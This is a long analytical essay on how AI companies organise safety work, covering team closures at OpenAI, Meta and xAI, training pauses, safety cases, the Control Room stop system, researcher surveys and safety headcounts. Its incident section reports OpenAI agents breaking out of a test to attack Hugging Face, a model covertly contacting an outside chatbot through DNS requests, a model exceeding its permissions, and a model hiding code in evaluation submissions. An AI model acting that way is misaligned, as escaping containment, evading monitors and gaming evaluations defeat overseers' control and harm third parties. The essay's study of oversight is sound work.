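In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do policy research outside industry. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes his exit as one of a series. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported Brundage's decision, and he doesn't seem to have left in anger. But he wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that AI was unlikely to be as safe as possible "without a concerted effort to make it so", according to the CNBC story carried by NBC DFW.

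OpenAI's Mission Alignment team matters less than its name suggests, because the company described it to Data Phoenix as a "support function" that helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 and broke it up in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left by August.

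OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when it merged safety with research under a single new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the same time. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes his exit as part of a wider leadership shake-up. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*).

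In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute giving each subject to senior staff in existing teams. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a team divided this way still exists.

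| OpenAI team | Its job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control superintelligence | Closed in May 2024, about 25 people reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were | Closed in October 2024, staff reassigned |
| Mission Alignment | Explain OpenAI's mission | Closed in early 2026, seven people reassigned |
| Safety teams generally | Make OpenAI's models safe | Merged with research in July 2026 |
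| Preparedness | Assess and contain catastrophic risks | Divided by subject in July 2026, though OpenAI denies disbanding it |

There is a reasonable case for dividing Preparedness. The Next Web notes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that its members may not know the models best. Many security departments have moved specialists into product teams for the same reasons.

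The drawback is that specialists can miss dangers that involve more than one subject. An AI agent might break into a laboratory's ordering system and buy the ingredients for a pathogen. The cyber specialists might consider the break-in minor, and the biologists might assume that nobody can get past the laboratory's checks. Somebody has to consider both risks together. If Jain has the time and staff to do that, OpenAI has kept the useful part of a central team.

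Money may have mattered more than either argument. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* describes the change as part of OpenAI's preparations to go public, when Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

### Meta and xAI

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members joined the group building Meta's generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products, and that they would still support responsible AI across the company. The team had worked mainly on harms such as bias, not on superintelligence. Google made similar changes. Axios reported in 2024 that both companies defended spreading safety work across teams instead of isolating it in one, while critics thought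 a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and take part in decisions.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well sharing responsibility for safety among departments worked at Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. None of these departments stopped something that most parents would have objected to immediately, though a separate safety team might have missed it too.

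In February 2026, two former employees of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, told The Verge that it neglected safety. One called safety a "dead org" there, and the other said that Elon Musk, who ran the company, wanted Grok to be "more unhinged". Grok had recently produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Musk reportedly answered the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job.

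A safety department without power can give engineers an excuse to take less care, and it can reassure the public while changing nothing in the product. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, is a fair example.

But people who share a job often leave it to each other. Suppose five engineers are all responsible for checking an image filter before each release, and each is 80% likely to assume a colleague has done it. About a third of releases (0.8⁵) would go unchecked. If one engineer had sole responsibility and forgot one time in ten, only a tenth would.

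Making safety everyone's job also requires managers to want it done. The two former employees' complaint was that they thought the head of xAI saw safety as censorship, not that the company had put safety work in the wrong department. If they were right, a separate team wouldn't have helped much either. Both spoke anonymously after leaving, and people who leave a company are not a fair sample of those who worked there.

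### Companies founded for safety

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to build powerful AI safely. The company competes with OpenAI and uses its own models for safety research. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its mission against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors.

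Anthropic still has specialist safety teams, even though everyone there has joined for the sake of safety. One of them, Alignment Science, tries to defeat the company's own safeguards. The shared purpose also hasn't stopped Anthropic's models from misbehaving, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would work on safety and capabilities together, as technical problems, and advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it would not have to compromise safety to meet a product deadline.

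This deals directly with the commercial pressure that Leike complained about, but it also gives up the correction that comes from customers finding faults. Barak and LeCun both rely on that sort of correction, though Barak trusts it less. By the end of 2025 the company had released no model, and outsiders could not check whether safety was ahead. It also still answered to investors, who had put in about $3 billion and presumably wanted a return.

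### Who stopped the work in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. News of the merger of safety and research had come out on 11 July, so the merger wasn't a response to the attack, and it was too recent to be a likely cause.

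OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In early August it had also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, because the model's hacking skills might have reached the level that OpenAI calls critical. In September a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. It contacted an outside chatbot by putting messages into DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up website addresses. OpenAI stopped that run and paused training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

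The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's next release was GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it too had paused some work, halting outside cyber evaluations and stopping the use of some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This was an unusual direction for integration, since it moved people from building products to protecting them. Only part of this work is AI safety research, because making a service crash less often does nothing to prevent deception by AI models. The move still suggests that Anthropic had too few people working on these problems, and that a company can reassign people quickly when its leaders decide to.

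OpenAI stopped work several times after it had merged safety with research and divided Preparedness, which counts against the view that only a separate team can make a company stop. Superalignment was a separate team, and it couldn't get the chips it asked for. A safety team needs authority, or the support of someone who has it.

The pauses are weaker evidence of good safety management than they may seem. OpenAI began the first one after its agents had attacked another company, when politicians and journalists were already asking questions. Almost any company would do something at that point. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is better evidence, because OpenAI made it before releasing the model and gave up a product launch. But the executives could still have chosen to release it. A case where safety staff wanted to stop a release and the executives didn't would be more informative. The Next Web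 notes that OpenAI hasn't said who decided to slow Astra in August, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone was overruled.

### Safety cases and stop buttons

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more formal system, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company now also uses *safety cases*, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have used them for decades. A safety case requires the people who want a training run to show that it is safe, whereas normally a safety researcher has to persuade the company that it is dangerous.

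A second system, Control Room, lets OpenAI enforce such decisions. According to The Insider, it works like this:

1. Every research job gets its own identifier. A job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.
2. Before the model produces an answer, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
3. If somebody has stopped the job, Control Room refuses. Another AI model watches the training of every frontier model and can also order a stop.
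4. If Control Room itself breaks down or comes under attack, it blocks every request until it is working again. This already applies to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

Stopping agents can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps each permission for a short time before checking it again. In that time, a thousand agents each writing 50 words a second could produce 1.75 million words. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

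This changes who can stop a run. OpenAI says a monitor caught the September model contacting the chatbot, and a monitor has no financial stake in the run. But people still decide what the monitors look for, whether a safety case is good enough and when a run may start again, and at OpenAI those people work for the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Monitors also work best when a model writes down its real reasoning, and OpenAI had found that Astra did this less dependably than Sol.

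In September, OpenAI fired three researchers who had worked to keep that reasoning readable. It dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after investigating whether they had given an outside safety researcher information about the design of its models. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules about sensitive information and weren't fired for raising concerns. The researchers say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story). They also argue that other safety staff will now be afraid to speak up, which OpenAI disputes (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

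Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have broken the rules because they thought outsiders needed to know. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to judge. Still, the dispute shows how weak a position internal safety staff can be in when the evidence of a danger is also a trade secret.

Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give staff from METR, an outside assessor, much the same access as an employee, though it told its own employees not to share the designs of its models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone could detect a model that planned to. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential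 information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The assessors' power also differs from a safety team's. They can tell the public that a model looks dangerous, but OpenAI decides whether to stop training it.

### Why the cases prove little about structure

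There are too few companies to separate the effects of these reorganisations from those of other changes happening at the same time. OpenAI closed Superalignment six months after its board tried to fire Altman, and divided Preparedness while getting ready to sell shares. Its models also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so it would probably have had more serious incidents in 2026 however it organised its safety work.

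Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, because journalists follow it closely and its former staff talk. xAI and Safe Superintelligence may have had worse disputes that nobody reported. Even OpenAI's staff had reason to keep quiet, because until May 2024 the company threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. Companies also have reason to overstate their safeguards in their own accounts, because they want customers and regulators to believe in those safeguards.

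A company could provide better evidence by publishing how often a safety review delayed or changed a release, and who made the final decision. Numbers from before and after a reorganisation could help outsiders see whether the reviews had become easier to pass. Outsiders would also need some measure of how dangerous the models were, because a company with safer models would have fewer delays too.

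### Whether safety staff mainly help to sell AI

Some people who worry about AI think nobody should take a safety job at these companies. They argue that the companies' main output is more powerful AI, and that safety staff help them produce it. Safety staff make the models more reliable, which brings in customers, and make the company look responsible, which attracts idealistic engineers and keeps regulators away. The company then spends the money on larger models. On this view, if nobody knows how to control the AI that eventually results, safety staff are helping to bring it closer, whatever they intend. Critics have also complained that 80,000 Hours' job board sent people who cared about safety to OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes for jobs such as product engineering or IT support.

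RLHF fits this argument, since it came from a safety team and made ChatGPT a better product. The usual reply is that alignment research is of little use unless the people building the most powerful systems apply it, and that a company without safety staff may not know how. Capabilities researchers may also take a danger more seriously if they have lunch with someone who worries about it. And only insiders can warn the public about something the company is hiding.

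The critics answer that competent engineers could apply published research without a safety team. They also expect laboratories to share their most important secrets only with senior people, so a new recruit would have little to reveal. Anyone who does reveal something can probably do so only once, and has to guess when it will matter most.

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a laboratory has a 20% chance of solving alignment, researchers elsewhere have an 80% chance if they get enough time, and one success is enough. If the chances are independent, the chance that somebody succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%. A recruit who raises the laboratory's chance by 0.01 percentage points raises the total by 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002 points. But if her work also speeds up AI, the others have less time, and a drop of only 0.0025 points in their chance would cancel her contribution,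 because 0.8 × 0.0025 is also 0.002.

If a solution found elsewhere helps only half the time, because laboratories ignore it or can't make it work, the outsiders' effective chance is 40%, and the recruit adds 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006 points. The outsiders' chance of finding a solution would have to fall by 0.015 points to cancel that out, six times as much as before. So a researcher has good reason not to join a laboratory if she trusts outsiders to find a solution and laboratories to use it, but she has more reason to join if she doubts that laboratories would use it, particularly if she could get them to.

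The calculation leaves out the possibility that safety staff slow a company down. OpenAI concedes that its new requirements delay its releases. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra kept OpenAI from launching it in October, though the company had another version to sell before the end of the year.

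## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

The people who argue publicly about safety jobs are a small, unusual part of the AI profession. LeCun and Ng on one side, and Yudkowsky and Russell on the other, are known partly for their opinions, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and asked for their reactions to arguments about risk. Gates selected 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations.

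The researchers were split on whether the alignment argument (that a capable system may pursue something its makers didn't intend) was valid. Those who rejected it often said that normal AI development would solve such problems, or that people would test systems and catch faults before release. Gates's team warns that the category for answers about normal development covered a wide mix of responses. It could therefore include people who hold the timing claim as well as people who hold the integration claim.

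Gates also has answers from 55 of the researchers on whether they would work on alignment themselves. Thirteen were potentially interested, though almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific question or some incentive. Among the rest, some had other priorities, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. That was a reasonable request in early 2022, but since then GPT-5.6 Sol has been reported hiding code in its submissions to METR.

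Thirteen out of 55 is 24%, which is probably too high for the whole group. Gates was less likely to ask people who thought AGI would never happen or who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. If the 42 people Gates didn't ask would all have said no, the figure would be 13%.

Many of the researchers also hardly knew the ideas they were reacting to. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Their opinions are weak evidence about whether the arguments are right, because one conversation could change what many of them believed. When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

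### How much safety research, and how soon

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four larger surveys since 2016. The biggest is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In October 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could find an address for who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and offered each participant $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Each person got a random selection of questions, so about 1,300 people answered each of the two most relevant here.

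One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with now. The other followed a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents were asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI.

| Answer | Priority society should give safety research | Value of working on Russell's problem today |
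|---|---|---|
| Much more | 34% | 9% |
| More | 36% | 22% |
| The same | 22% | 39% |
| Less | 6% | 22% |
| Much less | 2% | 8% |

The 70% who wanted more safety research seem to reject the strong form of the integration claim. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". Someone who thought capable systems would turn out safe anyway would have no reason to want more of it. But the question didn't cover who should do the work, so a respondent who wanted every engineer to spend a day a week on it would give the same answer as one who wanted a separate department.

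The answers are weaker evidence about the timing claim, because the survey's definition of safety research was nearly as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception. Its examples ranged from policy research to existential risk. Half the respondents also saw an example about bias, but seeing it made no difference to the results. Someone worried about deepfakes could want much more safety research without having any view on machines that don't exist yet.

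In the same survey, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. These answers would fit with many researchers thinking the problem is real but the work is premature. Respondents might also have rated its value lower because it is hard and a year's work wouldn't achieve much, or because they thought enough people were already working on it.

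Few researchers seem to fully accept the claim that work on the problem can't be useful until the technology exists, though. Only 8% chose "much less valuable", the natural answer for someone who believes that. Many may be closer to Hanson's view that a little work is worth doing now and most of it can wait.

These percentages describe only the people who replied, and one reader of the AI Impacts announcement objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey at all. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though people with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. They could compare response rates by career but not by how worried people were. If 70% of the 15% who replied wanted more safety research, a majority of everyone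 invited would want it too, as long as at least about 46% of those who didn't reply agreed. The bias would therefore have to be large to reverse the result on priorities, though a small one could tip the result on Russell's problem either way.

Most respondents (55%) also said that people's concerns about future AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

### Whether opinion moved as the systems improved

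In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. In the December 2024 survey, published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 72% wanted it prioritised more or much more, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

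With samples of 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the 19-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two later rises of two points each could easily be. So the shift came before ChatGPT, and the figure hardly changed as AI improved over the next two years. The shift may even have come before GPT-3. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an earlier survey of machine learning researchers in which 68% already wanted safety to have more priority, although that survey defined safety differently.

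But respondents compare the amount of safety work they want with the current amount, which changes. A researcher who wanted twice as much safety work in 2022 might have got it by 2024 and still want twice as much again. Demand can therefore grow even when the survey results stay flat. Grace and colleagues report that researchers rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

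Researchers' forecasts changed more than their views on priorities. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and a 50% chance by 2042 in the December 2024 survey. Under Hanson's rule, people should therefore start building a safety field 19 years earlier.

However, that date depends heavily on how the question is worded. When researchers in the 2024 survey were asked instead when every *occupation* could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later, even though the two questions describe almost the same event. Their forecasts are therefore not a reliable guide to how much time is left.

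A newer but lower-quality source is an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought that reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Supporters of the timing claim should be in the second group. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

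*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that leading researchers can treat a danger as urgent before the technology behind it exists. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 people from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although AI systems couldn't yet improve themselves repeatedly. The interviewers had sought these people out, so they weren't a random sample. But the interviews included company researchers, whom AI Impacts' surveys probably reach least because their employers now publish less at the conferences it uses to find participants.

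Some safety specialists, however, have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Neither had concluded that it was too early for safety research.

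### What the disagreement rests on

The software engineer Jeff Kaufman spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about the risk from superintelligence, to decide how seriously to take it. *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) sorts what he heard into three positions. Most machine learning researchers, in his impression, thought AGI was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like or to make progress on its safety. They considered the agenda in *Concrete Problems* good machine learning research, but no particular help with superintelligence. People working towards AGI more often thought it might resemble current systems, in which case lessons from those systems would carry over. A third group, mostly around MIRI, wanted a theory of intelligence first.

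He thought the first two groups differed mainly over whether AGI would look like the systems of the day. So the researchers who called the work premature were making a prediction about AI, not necessarily applying a general principle about technology. Some would presumably have changed their minds if they had expected AGI to come from the methods they were already using. Five years later, Gates similarly found that people who accepted the alignment argument were quite likely to believe that AGI would happen.

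The researchers also disagreed about theoretical work. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Kaufman he worried that people concerned about AI risk were drawing conclusions that were consistent with each other but untested against the world. He argued that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. RLHF and MIRI's mathematics have since turned out much as he would have expected.

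In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman himself leaned towards thinking that the research itself would be easier and less likely to be misdirected if people did it later. But he saw value in having trained researchers and a respectable academic path ready in advance, and recommended slow, steady growth. He admitted that he would need to know much more about machine learning to judge between the experts.

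Researchers can expect problems to get fixed along the way without believing that safety research should wait until the technology exists. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports that all five expected AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and expected developers to learn from those failures instead of patching the fault and carrying on. Yet Shah later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, and Christiano had already spent years on RLHF.

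Gleave said that many AI researchers thought safety research was very premature, since hundreds of times more people would work on it closer to the time it was needed. He partly agreed, and concluded that people should lay foundations for those later researchers to use. He was less sure that the later researchers would start early enough. AI researchers seemed to him almost obsessed with flashy results, whereas aeronautical engineers focus on reliability, so he didn't expect the field to build safe systems until strong commercial or outside pressure forced it to.

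Bergal noticed that although most of the people she interviewed were technical researchers, much of their reasoning wasn't technical. An economist or sociologist might be better able to judge whether developers will correct a dangerous system or hack around the fault and redeploy it, because the question is about organisations and incentives. The integration claim depends on the answer. A poll of people who publish at machine learning conferences can show what they intend to do, but they have no special knowledge of what their employers will do when a fix would cost money. Shah and Christiano both said that evidence of how institutions handle such problems could change their minds.

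### The costs of a separate field

Kaufman also worried that machine learning researchers in general would come to see safety as someone else's job, because many of those he interviewed strongly disliked MIRI's work. Supporters of the integration claim have the same worry about companies with a safety department.

Some safety researchers think their movement has been too insular and has relied on overly theoretical arguments. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI, draws on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the movement had made, they gave very different answers, but these two were among the most common themes. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. Everyone interviewed took the risk from AI at least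 somewhat seriously, so the complaint about insularity came from insiders with little reason to exaggerate it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the separation came about. For years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about somebody trying to recruit them to a religion. Safety researchers built their own training programmes and published on their own forums, with money from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

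The article gives examples of the problems this causes. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety don't read their work and so rediscover existing methods. A group of critics compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers saw what they hoped to see. The critics note that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that AGI was near. If the critics are right, outsiders should discount some of the evidence that safety researchers offer against the timing claim.

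The interviews draw on a small, overlapping group of people. Gleave, who founded FAR AI, was one of AI Impacts' five optimists, one of the 17 experts and one of Transformer's sources. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, appears in the FAR AI interviews and Transformer's article, and co-authored the 2025 interview study on automating research.

The insularity of AI safety research has also sped it up. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Doing the research inside AI companies creates a different bias. A former OpenAI researcher said staff there needed much less evidence to publish a claim about how good AI would be than one about its drawbacks.

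None of this evidence measures how much separation harms the research, and specialists don't have to isolate themselves. The cryptographers who prepared for quantum computers were also a separate profession, but they let outsiders try to break their candidate algorithms.

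## How many people work on safety, and what the ratios mean

A small profession can easily become insular, and by most counts AI safety is still very small. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and about 500 in other work, such as policy and campaigning. Two people working half time count as one FTE. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

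### Counting organisations

McAleese counted safety researchers by organisation, because nobody keeps a register of them. He searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, and listed about 70 technical groups and nearly 50 others. For each, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then guessed how many people worked on safety. His guesses for the technical groups included 50 full-time equivalents at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

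He then fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025. Technical staff grew by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%, while the non-technical side grew by roughly 30%. These rates are shaky because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so the curves miss any growth within organisations. For example, his data give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

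His 2022 and 2025 estimates imply that technical staff grew by about 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from organisations he missed the first time. His new data show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas his old data showed fewer than 50. One reader reasoned that if he is still missing people at the same rate, the true number is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600.

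Other readers corrected individual entries, some up and some down. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. He added that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Another reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a stand-in for the field.

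Counting temporary researchers could change the total a great deal. A spring 2026 review of hiring in AI safety projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. If each spent three months on research, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs, which is about McAleese's total for the whole technical field. The same review found no reliable count of everyone working on AI safety in 2026.

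### Dividing by capabilities researchers

The number of capabilities researchers is even less certain. In March 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, guessed that the world had about 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, or roughly 300 to one. To support the first number, he cited the 30,000 people who had attended a single machine learning conference. People still use a range of 30,000 to 100,000, though it only combines that attendance figure with his guess.

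A firmer starting point is the 18,459 published researchers whom AI Impacts could reach for its 2023 survey. That is a count of real people, but it includes students and some safety researchers, and leaves out company staff who don't publish. Here is what McAleese's totals give with each figure:

| Capabilities researchers | 600 technical safety FTEs | 1,100 safety FTEs of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
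| 18,459 (authors AI Impacts could reach) | 1 to 31 | 1 to 17 |
| 30,000 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 27 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 167 | 1 to 91 |

The largest ratio is about ten times the smallest, and correct arithmetic can produce either. The right-hand column is also an unfair comparison, because it counts people who work on AI policy as safety staff but leaves out the lobbyists, salespeople and investors on the other side.

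A reader of McAleese's estimate suggested that capabilities staff are growing faster than safety staff. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine learning papers published each year had been doubling every two years. The reader estimated that capabilities research grows by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% and safety by 21%, a ratio of 1 safety researcher to 50 capabilities researchers becomes 1 to 100 in a little over six years. But many of OpenAI's new employees sell or support its products, some of the extra papers are about safety, and the 21% is probably too low. These figures are a reason to doubt that safety is catching up, but they are too rough to show how fast it is falling behind.

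### Counting inside the companies

Companies know who works for them, so they could provide much better numbers, but they declined when Olson (2026) asked for them for her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The column, which Mint also published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports an estimate of 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees, which is about 3.4%, or one safety employee for every 28 others.

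Glass.ai defined safety workers broadly. It counted security staff, people working to stop chatbots from worsening users' psychosis, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid to find faults. But it could easily have missed employees without public profiles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low and again declined to give their own. xAI didn't reply.

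McAleese's figures for the same companies, including their policy staff, add up to 105, and he listed nobody at xAI. Six months of hiring can't explain most of the difference. He listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, while Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there. That summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more people than Glass.ai had found in all of the company's safety work.

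Olson's denominator is also broader than in most safety ratios because it includes accountants and recruiters. If only half of the 11,000 employees worked on capabilities, the ratio would be about 1 to 15. So the companies could have a much higher share of safety researchers than the field as a whole, or they could just define safety more broadly.

### People on the line

An invented company shows how much the definition can do. It has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 640 design, train and sell ordinary product features. Nobody would call those 640 safety staff. The other 360 are harder to classify:

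| Work | People | Reason to count it as safety | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 40 | It aims to keep future models under control | Some results also make models more useful |
| Evaluation | 30 | It looks for dangerous abilities | The same tests show which product to improve |
| RLHF | 60 | It teaches models to do what users intend | It makes models easier to sell |
| Content filters | 50 | They block instructions for weapons | They also block swearing |
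| Security | 80 | It stops thieves from copying the model | It also protects the payroll |
| Reliability | 100 | It stops agents from deleting the wrong files | It also keeps the website running |

The company could truthfully report any of three ratios, depending on whom it counts as working on safety. If it counts only alignment researchers, the ratio is 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. Adding the people who work on evaluation makes it 1 to 13, and counting all 360 people makes it 1 to 1.8.

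Each row is easier to settle by asking which danger the count is about than by asking what the work is for, because one piece of work can have two purposes, as RLHF does. An engineer who keeps a website running does nothing about a model that deceives its developers. A security engineer who guards the model against theft helps prevent misuse by whoever would have stolen it. People worried about different dangers will therefore be right to count different employees.

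Job titles are a poor guide to how many people work on safety. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described two separate safety jobs at the leading AI companies. Researchers try out ideas for making models safer, and engineers build the ones that work into the product. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Companies mostly fill these engineering posts from their own staff. An engineer may work full time on safety but still have the title "software engineer", so a LinkedIn search for safety staff would probably miss her.

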